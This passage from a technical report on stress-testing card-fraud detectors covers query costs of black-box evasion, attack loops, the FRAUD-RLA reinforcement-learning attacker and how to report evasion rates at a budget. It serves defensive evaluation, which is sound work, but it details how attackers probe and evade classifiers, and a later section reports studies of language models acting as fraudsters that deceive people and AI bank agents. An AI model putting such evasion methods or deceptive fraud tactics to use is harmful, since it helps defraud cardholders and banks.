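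The flags are a bigger problem for an attacker than the total. To prove that nothing cheaper than C will pass, the attacker has to be flagged at all 40 corners, which costs $600 at $15 per flag. An attacker who only wants a profitable fraud can skip this proof and use the first corner that passes at an acceptable price.

Finding a near-minimal evasion takes many more queries when only the accepted region is convex, as with an anomaly detector that accepts payments close to a typical one. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method that samples points from the accepted region and repeatedly cuts away the part farther from the target. It succeeds with high probability, but, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows like D⁵, where D is the number of features. For 20 features D⁵ is 3.2 million, so an attack that needs only polynomially many queries may still be impractical for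 a fraudster.

The number of queries needed depends just as much on how the attacker measures cost. When costs add up in dollars, 280 queries are enough for the same 20 features and 10% tolerance. If cost were straight-line distance instead, as in many image attacks, and the flagged region were convex, any method would need at least 7 million queries in the worst case.

Both sets of theorems assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of values, and starts with one accepted and one flagged input. They also assume that the classifier doesn't change and always gives the same verdict on the same input. These conditions rarely all hold for fraudsters. Lowd and Meek leave noisy classifiers as an open question. Nelson and colleagues list noise, partly known features and the difficulty of turning feature values back into real objects as obstacles. The cost formula also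 fits stolen cards poorly, because a card's price doesn't depend on how much it differs from the last one.

The theorems don't cover most tree models either. Random forests and XGBoost divide the inputs into many boxes and can accept some boxes while flagging their neighbours, so usually neither region is convex.

### Why evading takes less than copying

The attacker needs only one good accepted input, so they don't have to map the whole boundary. Suppose the limit on the amount could differ for each of 365 device ages, and finding each limit by binary search takes about 10 queries. Mapping the whole boundary would take about 3,650 queries, but a fraudster whose device is four days old needs only the 10 that find the limit for that age.

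Nelson and colleagues make the same point more generally. After any set of queries, many classifiers still fit the verdicts. An attacker who wants to copy the model has to keep querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere. For general convex regions, the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the number of features. An attacker who only wants to evade the model can stop as soon as one input would get past every remaining candidate with only small changes to the attack. A test showing that a model is hard to copy is therefore weak evidence that it's hard to evade.

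### The loop behind most decision-based attacks

The boundaries of neural networks are usually too irregular for these theorems, so decision-based attacks improve a solution step by step. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a loop that most of them share:

1. Find a boundary point. The attacker takes the original input and an altered version that passes, and searches along the line between them, usually by halving.
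2. Estimate a better direction. The attacker makes small random changes around that point and uses the verdicts to work out which way the boundary comes closer to the original input.
3. Choose a step. The attacker moves in that direction, tries larger or smaller steps, and starts again from the new point.

HopSkipJump, one of the attacks priced earlier, used 93% of its queries on single checks, mostly to estimate directions, and 7% on measuring distances to the boundary, while OPT used 98% on measuring distances. This split affects how far an attacker can reduce flags, because distance measurements can use the stepping searches from the one-dimensional example, which obtain about 10 bits from a single flag when there are 1,000 steps. A single check beside the boundary has an even chance of being flagged, so it yields about two bits per flag, and Debenedetti and colleagues see no easy way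 to improve on that.

The loop works poorly on payments. Card type has no value halfway between Visa and Mastercard, so a search that keeps halving the distance between two payments with different card types soon runs out of points to test. Small random changes are also a problem, because device type can't change by a small amount.

The search can miss better attacks on tree models even when every feature is numerical. Suppose a tree declines payments above €300 from devices less than ten days old, and above €800 from older ones. A fraudster with a four-day-old device finds the boundary at €300. Changing the device age by a few hours doesn't change any verdicts there, so the loop finds no benefit in waiting, although six more days would raise the limit by €500. Larger random changes might reveal this, but the verdicts would then be less informative about the boundary nearby.

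Debenedetti and colleagues prove that distance measurements need far fewer flags. Their proof assumes that the distance to the boundary changes smoothly with direction, but with a decision tree that distance can jump.

Rounding and repairing values, as Cartella and colleagues did in their loan test, makes the loop usable on tabular data. Even then, an attack may fail only because the loop didn't suit the model.

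### Searches built for tables

The greedy search of Kireev and colleagues avoids the problem by ranking single changes by score improvement per dollar, but it needs scores and thousands of lookups. A fraudster who sees only verdicts can't rank changes that all end in a decline. The nearest equivalent is to try the possible disguises in order of expected profit. Trying the cheapest first makes little sense when one disguise costs 10 cents more than another and a decline costs $15.

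Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combined two searches. The first uses the model's weights to find the direction that most increases its error. It penalises changes that break the rules between features and repairs the input after each step. If that fails, a genetic search mixes and mutates a population of altered inputs and keeps the best. At the study's settings of 100 generations with 100 new candidates each, the genetic search makes about 10,000 model calls per input. The study reports running time, not query counts.

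The tests covered five neural networks on four datasets, including Lending Club loans. The attack limits the distance from the original input but not the cost. The next table converts the loan results into the share of initially detected bad loans that the attack got past the model. It also shows BF\*, an earlier search that Kireev and colleagues helped develop.

| Network | BF\* | Constrained adaptive attack |
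|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 12% | 89% |
| RLN | 43% | 100% |
| VIME | 21% | 96% |
| STG | 20% | 19% |
| TabNet | 27% | 99% |

BF\* doesn't handle rules between features, which probably explains much of the gap. But it did slightly better on the STG model, despite being weaker on average.

This kind of search also worked against tree models. The genetic stage alone cut XGBoost's accuracy on the bad loans from 68.3% to 9.1%, and a random forest's from 64.3% to 22.3%. Attacks built on the neural networks cut the random forest's accuracy to 5.3%, so a tester who had run only the direct attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

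The constrained adaptive attack needs the model's weights and scores, so it can't represent a thief at a checkout, who sees neither. It could represent an attacker searching on a surrogate model, or show how much a leaked model would be worth to them.

The attacker in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a thief who sees only verdicts. The attack ranks features by influence, makes increasingly large changes until the verdict flips, and then halves the distance back towards the original. Finally, it restores features to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the input still passes. On a dataset of credit card applications, it succeeded against 96% to 100% of inputs across eight models, including XGBoost and random forests.

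These results are less informative about query budgets than they look, because Kazoom and colleagues report iterations, with a maximum of 10, rather than queries. By their analysis, the final stage alone can take up to one query per feature for each allowed update, or 150 queries for 15 features and ten updates. The ranking uses SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. SHAP normally needs many evaluations of the model, often including its scores, and Kazoom and colleagues don't count these evaluations. One of the 100% results is also against a model that was only 53% accurate before the attack.

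None of these three methods has a published success rate at 48 queries. Until someone measures one, a tester can use the methods to search offline but shouldn't present their success rates as what a fraudster with thirty cards would achieve.

### Choosing the simulated attacker

No single search is best everywhere, so a tester should run several. For card payments, a reasonable set includes random feasible changes as a control, a search that steps through transaction amounts, a search that tries disguises in order of expected profit, a decision-based search adapted to categorical features, and, if the attacker has data, an offline search on a surrogate model. The first three are easy to build and may well be the strongest at small query budgets.

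Each attack then needs tuning to the cost that the tester is counting. Researchers set most published attacks to minimise total queries. Applying the published results of Debenedetti and colleagues to the prices of $0.10 and $15 gives these approximate costs per image:

| Attack | Search for the boundary | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Halving | 9,731 | 4,975 | $75,600 |
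| OPT | Two stages | 23,200 | 1,220 | $20,600 |
| OPT | One stage | 1,670,000 | 686 | $178,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Halving | 1,752 | 953 | $14,500 |
| RayS | Halving | 328 | 244 | $3,700 |
| RayS | Two stages, stopping early | 215 | 138 | $2,100 |
| RayS | One stage, stopping early | 390 | 103 | $1,600 |

(RayS works under a different limit on changes, so its costs aren't comparable with the others.)

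Using two stages costs much less than either alternative for OPT, as in the one-dimensional example. A single stage is cheapest for RayS because the attacker can stop measuring once a new direction is clearly better. Tuned OPT still costs more than untuned HopSkipJump, so an attacker who has tuned one attack still needs to try others.

The length of the search also needs testing. On a botnet dataset, Simonetto and colleagues found that one network's accuracy was 94% after 100 generations of the genetic search, 24% after 200 and 0% after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 would have called it robust. But a longer search can also weaken the attack. On the loan data, TabTransformer's accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when the search ran for 1,000 generations, apparently because the search discarded successful versions it had already found, so a simulated attacker should save every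 accepted version.

The best attack can change with the budget. In the image tests, RayS did better than HopSkipJump when few flagged queries were allowed, but worse when many were. The tester should therefore compare attacks at each budget and keep the highest evasion rate. Choosing the best attack on one set of frauds and measuring its evasion rate on another helps prevent luck from inflating the result.

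Adding up the successes of different attacks can overstate the evasion rate at a fixed query budget. Suppose one attack evades detection on 30 of 100 frauds, and another on 25, including 15 that the first missed. Together they cover 45, but an attacker who tries the second whenever the first fails may need twice the budget. The evasion rate at the original budget is 30%, unless the tester builds a combined attacker that splits that budget between the two attacks and succeeds on more than 30 frauds.

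## Simulating an attacker for whom every probe is a real transaction

So far, an accepted payment has counted only as a cost to the fraudster, but at a checkout it also delivers goods. If a fraudster looks for a shop's limit by halving, starting at $500, and keeps the full value of every accepted payment, the ten payments bring in about $2,500 on average, against search costs of $76. Going up in steps of $1 was slightly cheaper, at $65, but the first ten payments of that search bring in at most $55.

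A fraudster therefore often has no reason to probe before committing fraud, because an accepted probe is already a successful fraud and a declined one may mean losing the card. With each new card, the fraudster chooses between repeating what has worked best so far and trying something that might work better. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

### Two patterns and twenty cards

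Suppose a fraudster has 20 cards, each good for one payment, and two patterns to choose from, such as ordering from a sports shop or from an electronics shop. The fraudster knows nothing about either pattern, so every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each. A simple plan is to try both patterns on n cards each and then use the more successful one for all the remaining cards. The expected number of accepted payments is

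n + (20 − 2n)·(4n + 3) ÷ (6(n + 1))

The first term is what the 2n test payments earn, since half of them pass on average. The fraction at the end is the average acceptance rate of the pattern that did better in the test.

| Cards used for testing | Accepted payments, of 20 | If test payments earned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 11.75 | 8.75 |
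| 10 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0 |

Testing with four cards is best, though six is almost as good. If the test payments earned nothing, using four cards would be worse than picking a pattern without testing. A tester who models probing as a separate phase may therefore conclude that a small fraudster can't afford to learn, when the test payments earn back most of the cost of learning.

This choice is known as a two-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) surveys research on it and gives a rule of thumb for the test-then-commit plan. With no prior knowledge, about √(2T) of the T trials should be used for testing, or slightly fewer when T is small. For 20 cards, this is about six.

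A fraudster can do better than committing after a fixed test by reconsidering after every verdict. Jacko compared strategies over 120 to 2,400 trials. Splitting the trials evenly throughout gave the worst average result. Strategies that always chose the option with the best results so far also did badly, because they often settled on the worse option too early.

A large gang loses relatively little by having to learn which pattern is better. The fraudster with 20 cards would get 13.3 payments accepted if they knew the better pattern in advance, so having to learn it loses them about 1.6 payments, or 12%. Jacko puts the loss at about five successes over 3,000 trials with the best possible strategy.

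### How FRAUD-RLA works

Real fraudsters choose among far more than two patterns, because they can vary the amount, time and shop. Researchers have modelled this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) models a fraudster with a stolen card as making a sequence of decisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment* (El-Awady, 2021) applies reinforcement learning to a simplified card fraud detector that combines a linear model with business rules.

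FRAUD-RLA, the attack that Lunghi and colleagues published in 2025, needs neither training data nor the cardholder's history. It divides a payment's features into those the attacker can control (such as the amount), those the attacker knows but cannot change (such as the card's brand), and those the attacker does not know (such as the card's past payments). An analysis of industrial data in Lunghi's doctoral thesis found that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal, which supports treating some features as unknown.

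Each round of the attack is one payment:

1. The attacker receives a card and reads its known features.
2. A small neural network turns them into a bell-shaped probability distribution over the controllable features.
3. The attacker draws one set of values from this distribution and submits the payment.
4. The reward is 1 if the payment passes both the fraud model and a set of rules, and 0 if it doesn't.
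5. A standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, changes the network so that values like the accepted ones become more likely. It limits the size of each change, which keeps a few lucky payments from redirecting the whole attack.

FRAUD-RLA learns both the centre and the width of the distribution from which it draws payments. A wide distribution produces varied payments that the attacker can learn from, while a narrow one mostly repeats what has worked. FRAUD-RLA also learns which features should vary together, since a large amount may pass at a luxury shop but not at a bakery.

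Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of data: simulated card payments from a public generator, the anonymised 2013 card payments that Fok and colleagues also used, and artificial clusters of points unrelated to payments. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, and added a rule that declines payments with extreme values.

Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, in which the attacker copies the behaviour of genuine customers. The mimicry attacker fits a statistical distribution to a sample of payments and draws the controllable features from that distribution. It never learns from the detector's verdicts. They tried four types of distribution and used the best one for the comparison. A sample of 1,000 payments worked about as well as the full training set.

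The table shows the share of payments accepted over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. In the rows for the 2013 data, the attacker controls a quarter of the features, knows another quarter and can't see the rest.

| Data and target | Attacker's position | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, random forest | Controls every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
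| Generated, random forest | Customer and merchant history unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Generated, neural network | Controls every feature | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Generated, neural network | Customer and merchant history unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| 2013 payments, random forest | Controls a quarter | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| 2013 payments, neural network | Controls a quarter | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

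The attack's success depended heavily on the fraud model. On the generated data, the random forest caught 82% of frauds in an ordinary test and the neural network 81%, so a tester would have had little reason to prefer either. But when the attacker couldn't see or change the payment history, FRAUD-RLA got 28% of its payments past the random forest and 97% past the neural network. The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so 28% is a modest gain for 4,000 attempts.

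It's less clear that random forests are hard to evade in general. The evasion rate is much higher on the 2013 data, and a stronger search might have raised it on the generated data too. As with the decision tree in the previous section, small changes to a payment often don't change how a forest classifies it, so they give an attack like this little information.

Mimicry did well when the attacker controlled every feature, including the aggregated ones. Lunghi and colleagues consider this very unlikely in practice, because a thief can't choose a card's history. When the attacker couldn't control the history, a purchase that otherwise looked ordinary usually failed to evade detection. FRAUD-RLA presumably found less ordinary values that outweighed a suspicious history in the neural network's score.

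### Running averages and the latest success rate

The percentages in the table are running averages, so they include all the failures from the period when the attack was still learning. Against the random forest with every feature controllable, FRAUD-RLA had about 370 successes after 1,000 payments and 3,000 after 4,000. The last 3,000 payments therefore brought about 2,630 successes, a rate of 88%. The same subtraction gives the marginal rates, meaning the rates within each stretch, for the other cases:

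| Data and target | Attacker's position | Payments 1–300 | 301–1,000 | 1,001–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, random forest | Controls every feature | 15% | 46% | 88% |
| Generated, random forest | History unknown | 24% | 25% | 29% |
| Generated, neural network | Controls every feature | 72% | 92% | 90% |
| Generated, neural network | History unknown | 80% | 99% | 98% |
| 2013 payments, random forest | Controls a quarter | 46% | 62% | 66% |
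| 2013 payments, neural network | Controls a quarter | 88% | 97% | 97% |

(Rounding in the published figures can shift the last two columns by about a point.)

In the first row, FRAUD-RLA's success rate can correctly be given as 15%, 75% or 88%, depending on where the count starts and stops. Its running average of 75% is clearly below mimicry's 86%, but by the last stretch it was doing as well as mimicry or slightly better. The running average is the right figure for the attacker's total income. Mimicry would have had about 440 more payments accepted over the whole run, and at its final rate of 88%, FRAUD-RLA would need more than 10,000 further payments to catch up. The marginal rate is more useful to a defender who wants to know what an experienced attacker will do next.

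Neither figure covers the fraudster with thirty cards, because the earliest published result is for 300 payments. At the 15% average success rate over those 300, thirty payments would bring four or five successes, though the rate was probably lower at the very start. That average is still above the earlier break-even point of 10.3%, so at the same prices the first 300 payments would earn about $2,300 while the attack was still learning.

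### Which way the assumptions push the results

Using balanced data probably makes FRAUD-RLA look weaker than it is. Lunghi and colleagues used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, but Zeng and colleagues report that only 0.17% of payments in the original 2013 data were fraudulent. On the generated data, 95% of the payments that the random forest flagged were fraudulent, which implies that it flagged about 4% of genuine ones. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, it would flag about 30 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. A real operator would probably have to raise the threshold, which would let more of the attacker's payments through.

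The attack was also not tuned to each dataset and started without knowledge of genuine payments. A gang with a sample of genuine payments could begin by mimicking them and then learn from the verdicts. Where FRAUD-RLA averaged 15% over its first 300 payments, this combined attacker might start near 86%. It would be worth adding to a tester's set of simulated attackers.

Most of the other assumptions favour the attacker. The detector never changes, whereas real detectors are retrained. At the ten payments a day assumed for the thirty-card fraudster, 4,000 payments would take more than a year. A gang could work faster by using many cards at once, but it would then have to submit payments before seeing the results of earlier ones. Each round also starts afresh, so a run of declines never makes the next payment from the same device look more suspicious.

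The simulated attacker's feedback is immediate and always correct. If 20% of payments failed for unrelated reasons, an 88% success rate would fall to 70% even if the attack learned just as well, and the attack would probably learn more slowly. FRAUD-RLA would also count a payment as a success, and keep repeating the pattern, even if a later review blocked the card. Mimicry ignores verdicts, so bad feedback wouldn't mislead it.

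FRAUD-RLA gives every accepted fraud a reward of 1, whether it is worth $5 or $500. Suppose $20 payments pass 95% of the time and $300 payments pass 40% of the time. FRAUD-RLA would learn to prefer the small payments, which earn an average of $19 per attempt, although the large ones earn $120. An attacker who maximised money would accept more declines, so the published success rates are probably too high for them. A tester can fix this by replacing the reward of 1 with the attacker's gain minus costs.

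The study limits the number of payments but not the number of cards. In its model, a decline blocks the card. The random forest accepts 15% of the first 300 payments, so the attacker would lose 255 cards to declines. If a card otherwise lasts for four accepted payments, the 45 successes would use up about 11 more. The full 4,000 payments would use about 1,750 cards, which would cost $35,000 at $20 each and which only a large operation could supply.

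For a fraudster with a few dozen cards, these results almost certainly overstate the danger. For a gang with thousands, it is less clear whether they do, because the balanced data and untuned attack make the danger look smaller. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi and colleagues asked how many cards an attacker needs to pose a realistic threat. FRAUD-RLA's results suggest that a few hundred may be enough against a weak neural network, while several thousand may achieve little against a random forest that relies on payment history.

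### Newer simulated fraudsters

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models a money launderer who learns from frozen accounts. The launderer estimates the detection threshold as the lowest risk score among those accounts, then splits transfers, changes their timing or route, or replaces accounts. These changes cost more the further they depart from the launderer's preferred plan. The estimate can improve only when the authorities freeze another account, so here too the criminal has to lose something useful in order to learn. The model assumes that the launderer can work out the risk scores, which people outside the bank normally can't see.

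Other recent studies use language models as fraudsters, mostly to deceive people or other AI systems. The attacker in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) opens with a standard scam message, reads the defender's response and rewrites the next message while keeping the same goal. A language model can draft several versions, and the attacker prefers the one with the fewest obvious signs of fraud. Only the message it sends counts towards a query budget, because the defender never sees the other drafts.

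Pai and Xian (2026) tested AI agents that handle customer service for a simulated bank. Their benchmark, *FraudBench*, is unrelated to the one of the same name by Zeng and colleagues. A language model plays a fraudulent caller who, in the adaptive scenarios, fails or gives something away and then switches to a request that would normally be acceptable. For example, the caller makes a near-miss guess at a recovery code and then offers the correct one. The four agents safely handled 49.5% to 64.5% of the 107 attacks, but only 4 to 9 of the 17 longest adaptive ones.

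These callers follow attack stories written in advance by people, so the results measure how well the agents retain earlier warning signs, not how quickly a fraudster would discover the trick. Each attack ran only once, the language model that played the caller also judged the outcome, and the caller lost nothing when a call failed. Pai and Xian avoided heavily safety-trained models for the caller because these often refused the role. A tester who overlooks such refusals would overestimate the bank's security.

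*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) placed ten fraudulent agents among 100 ordinary users on a simulated social network, with language models playing both. After the platform added fraud warnings, fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 obtained money in 50% of private chats, up from 45.8%. Ren and colleagues read this as adaptation, but the rise could be a single extra success, since 11 of 24 chats is 45.8% and 12 of 24 is 50%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the fraudster, the rate fell from 52.9% to 46.2%. Banning suspicious accounts had a much clearer effect, cutting DeepSeek-V3's rate to 6.7%, because fraudsters who could work around a warning could not make another attempt from a banned account.

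*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) covers fraud against AI agents that spend money, which is also a different problem. None of these studies tests a language model that has a limited number of cards and must get past a payment classifier. Such an attacker might do better than FRAUD-RLA over its first thirty payments, because it would already know roughly what ordinary purchases look like. Testing this would require success rates for the first 10, 20 and 30 cards, well before FRAUD-RLA's first published result.

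## Measuring the evasion rate at a stated budget

The tester needs a measure of a simulated attacker's success that others can check, whether the attacker maps the boundary first or learns from live payments. The evasion rate at budget B is the share of initially detected frauds for which the attacker finds, within that budget, a feasible version that the detector accepts.

Suppose a tester submits 200 undisguised frauds to a detector, which catches 160. A simulated attacker then keeps altering each of the 160 until a version passes or the detector has flagged a set number of attempts on that fraud.

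| Flagged queries allowed per fraud | Evasions, of 160 | Evasion rate | Missed in total, of 200 | Total missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 24 | 15% | 64 | 32% |
| 50 | 64 | 40% | 104 | 52% |
| 200 | 96 | 60% | 136 | 68% |

The 20% in the first row is the ordinary miss rate, which involves no attacker. If m is the ordinary miss rate and E(B) the evasion rate, the total missed share is

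m + (1 − m)·E(B)

At 50 flagged queries, the total share of frauds missed is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. A bank needs this total to estimate its losses, but it is a poor measure of how well the detector resists probing. A detector that missed 100 of the 200 frauds at first and only 4 more after probing would also have a total of 52%, but its evasion rate would be 4%.

Published success rates use different denominators. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a study of image classifiers, starts from correctly classified inputs and counts successes within n queries, which matches the definition here. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests whether disguised requests make language models give unsafe answers. Its attack success rate includes unsafe answers to requests that would have worked without a disguise, so the benchmark also measures a baseline rate using the original requests. By that method,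 the fraud test would have a success rate of 52%, a baseline of 20% and a rise of 32 percentage points, while the evasion rate for the same test, as defined here, is 40%.

### How much 160 frauds can tell

Another sample of 160 detected frauds would give a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty, and it works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when samples are small or rates are near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p among n frauds, its limits are

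(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For 64 evasions out of 160, the interval runs from about 33% to 48%. For 24 it is 10% to 21%, and for 96 it is 52% to 67%. Even if no fraud got through, the upper limit would be 2.3%.

Many tests use far fewer cases. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier attacks on commercial image classifiers used three to five images each, because every query cost money. Their own commercial test used 200. With five images, even five successes would give a lower confidence limit of 57% on the evasion rate.

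A large dataset can also leave very few frauds to test. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues keep a tenth of each dataset and use a fifth of that for testing. Only 0.17% of the 2013 card payments are fraudulent, so this leaves about ten frauds. If 4 out of 10 evaded detection, the 95% confidence interval for the evasion rate would be 17% to 69%. They repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, but caution that three may be too few for a dataset this unbalanced.

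### Why a rate needs a budget

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tests an attack on two detectors of malicious PDF files, PDFrate and Hidost. The attacker sees only whether the detector accepts a file. A separate program opens each altered file in a sealed environment to check that it is still malicious. The attack starts from 500 malicious files that both detectors reject.

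With no query limit, every method evaded both detectors on all 500 files, even a baseline that made random changes until something worked. The evasion rate was therefore the same for this baseline and the best method, a hill-climbing search that needed up to 450 times fewer detector queries.

When Dang and colleagues allowed 2,500 detector queries per file and made the detectors stricter, differences appeared among the hill-climbing search, a more efficient random search and an older method that uses the detector's scores.

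| Detector and threshold | Random search | Search using scores | Hill climbing, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 (normally 0.5) | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, −0.75 (normally 0) | 8% | 50% | 62% |

A modest change in PDFrate's threshold cut the best attack's success rate from 100% to 35%. An evasion rate therefore means little without the threshold and the share of legitimate inputs flagged at that threshold. PDFrate's developers found that thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 gave nearly the same accuracy, but card issuers probably have much less room to tighten theirs.

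The search that used only verdicts also beat the one that used scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They adapted a strong attack to use the model's highest score, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. More information doesn't guarantee a better search. A measured evasion rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access could achieve, because the tester may not have used the best possible search.

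The choice of budget matters most for frauds that are hard to disguise. *GreedyPixel* (2025) found that the query limit markedly changed results for images too, especially difficult ones. If few attacks succeed, the tester should check whether a larger budget would change that. *RobustBlack* (2024) did this by quadrupling the budget of two attacks on a hardened image classifier. One still succeeded only 2.56% of the time, compared with 81.08% on an ordinary classifier at the normal budget, so a shortage of queries probably didn't cause the low rate. In the fraud example, the evasion rate is still rising between 50 and 200 flagged queries, so 60% isn't the maximum.

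Readers also have to check what "budget" means. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, uses it to mean the size of the change to the input. Its budget settings range from 0.01 to 1 and do not specify how many queries an attacker makes.

### What the evasions are worth

Suppose each evasion earns the attacker $150, each flagged query costs $2, and accepted queries cost nothing. Successful searches use an average of 5, 20 and 60 flagged queries at the three limits, and every failed search reaches its limit.

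| | Limit of 10 | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 24 × $150 = $3,600 | 64 × $150 = $9,600 | 96 × $150 = $14,400 |
| Flagged queries, successes | 24 × 5 = 120 | 64 × 20 = 1,280 | 96 × 60 = 5,760 |
| Flagged queries, failures | 136 × 10 = 1,360 | 96 × 50 = 4,800 | 64 × 200 = 12,800 |
| Cost at $2 each | $2,960 | $12,160 | $37,120 |
| Profit | +$640 | −$2,560 | −$22,720 |
| Cost per evasion | $123 | $190 | $387 |

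A rational attacker would choose 10 from these limits. The limit with the highest evasion rate also produces by far the largest loss, because the attacker spends most of the money on frauds that never evade detection.

The extra evasions also become more expensive. Going from 10 to 50 flagged queries adds 40 evasions for $9,200, or $230 each. Going from 50 to 200 adds 32 for $24,960, or $780 each. Another flagged query is worth risking only if its chance of leading to an evasion is above 1.3% ($2 ÷ $150). That chance averages 1.6% over the first 10 flagged queries, 0.9% from there to 50, and 0.3% from 50 to 200. The most profitable limit could be slightly below or above 10, and a tester could find it by plotting the whole curve.

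These conclusions depend heavily on the price of a flagged query. The limit of 10 stops being profitable when a flagged query costs $2.43. At the $17 used earlier for a flagged card payment ($2 for trying and $15 for the failure), the same search would lose $21,560. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both total and flagged queries, so that readers can apply their own prices.

The example also describes a large operation, since even the limit of 10 leads to 1,480 flagged queries. The fraudster with thirty cards can have at most 24 flagged queries in the whole campaign, which would yield about 0.4 evasions at the same success rate.

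The average number of queries depends on whether failed searches are included. *STROKE* (2026), a study of image attacks, includes each failed search in its average at the query limit and reports figures for successes separately. At the limit of 50, the average is 38 flagged queries over all 160 frauds but only 20 over the successes. A tester who left out the queries from failed searches would calculate a profit of $7,040 instead of a loss of $2,560.

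The $7,040 would be right for an attacker who knew in advance which 64 frauds would pass. No attacker knows this exactly, but *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes one who tries to guess, with the aim of getting as many successes as possible from one query budget shared across many images. The attacker first uses a local surrogate model to find images that are likely to work, then uses the target's responses to decide which of the rest to pursue. A fraudster with a good surrogate could do the same, so a fixed allowance for every fraud may understate what such an attacker can earn.

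The detector also missed 40 frauds at the start, before any search. At $150 each, these bring in $6,000, so fraud can remain profitable even when searching for more evasions is not.

### When one pattern works many times

So far, each evasion has earned $150 once. If the fraudster can reuse each evading pattern on new cards, so that it works R times in all, the gain is R times as large while the search costs the same.

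| Limit | Profit | R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3,600·R − $2,960 | $640 | $7,840 | $18,640 |
| 50 | $9,600·R − $12,160 | −$2,560 | $16,640 | $45,440 |
| 200 | $14,400·R − $37,120 | −$22,720 | $6,080 | $49,280 |

The limit of 50 is the best of the three when R is between about 1.5 and 5.2, and the limit of 200 is the best when R is higher. These thresholds are the costs of an extra evasion, $230 and $780, divided by $150.

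A simple model shows what such values of R would require. If each further use passes with probability q, and the fraudster drops the pattern at the first decline, then R averages 1 ÷ (1 − q). An R of 1.5 needs a q of about 35%, and 5.2 needs about 81%. (This ignores the $2 for the final decline, which barely changes the result.)

There is some evidence that evasions carry over between inputs. When a sequence of changes works on one file, the score-based method in the PDF tests normally replays it on others. Dang and colleagues switched this feature off because their own methods had no equivalent. That makes the comparison of searches fairer, but the published rates may understate what the score-based method could do across all 500 files.

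*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) found that changing the same subset of features is usually enough to evade a tree-based model on many different inputs. This is a weaker form of reuse, because the attacker knows which features to change but still has to find the right values. Later searches are faster, but the finding doesn't show that a pattern that evaded the model once will do so again.

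A tester can estimate R by replaying each successful pattern with new cards on frauds that the attacker didn't use in the search. The tester should estimate R separately for each limit, since a pattern that took 150 flagged queries to find may fit one fraud very closely and fail on others, and should estimate it again after each update to the detector.

### Running the test

1. Fix the detector, its threshold and the list of frauds before any attack runs. Record how many legitimate payments the detector flags at that threshold.
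2. Submit every fraud unaltered. Use those that the detector accepts to calculate the ordinary miss rate, and give only the rest to the attacker.
3. Log every query with its contents, time, verdict and the card and device it used, from the attacker's very first query.
4. Plot the evasion rate twice, once against total queries and once against flagged queries.
5. Repeat the attack with different random seeds.
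6. Report the rate by number and by value, with the cost per evasion.

A single run with a limit of 200 flagged queries can give the evasion rate at every budget up to 200, but only if the attacker would behave the same way under a smaller limit. An attacker who plans around the budget might take small, safe steps with 200 flagged queries available and bigger risks with only 10, so the tester has to run each budget separately.

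The log should also count different kinds of work separately. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the stopping rule and separate counts for calls to the target model, calls that generate prompts and calls that judge the answers. In a fraud test, calls to a surrogate need their own count, because they take time and an attacker has a deadline. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing offline attacks by running time instead of number of steps, and found that some attacks reach higher success rates when given equal time.

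#### Searches that stop early

Some searches end before the attacker succeeds or reaches the limit, perhaps because the test server fails. Statisticians call these searches censored, because the tester knows that the fraud hadn't passed by that point but not what would have happened next.

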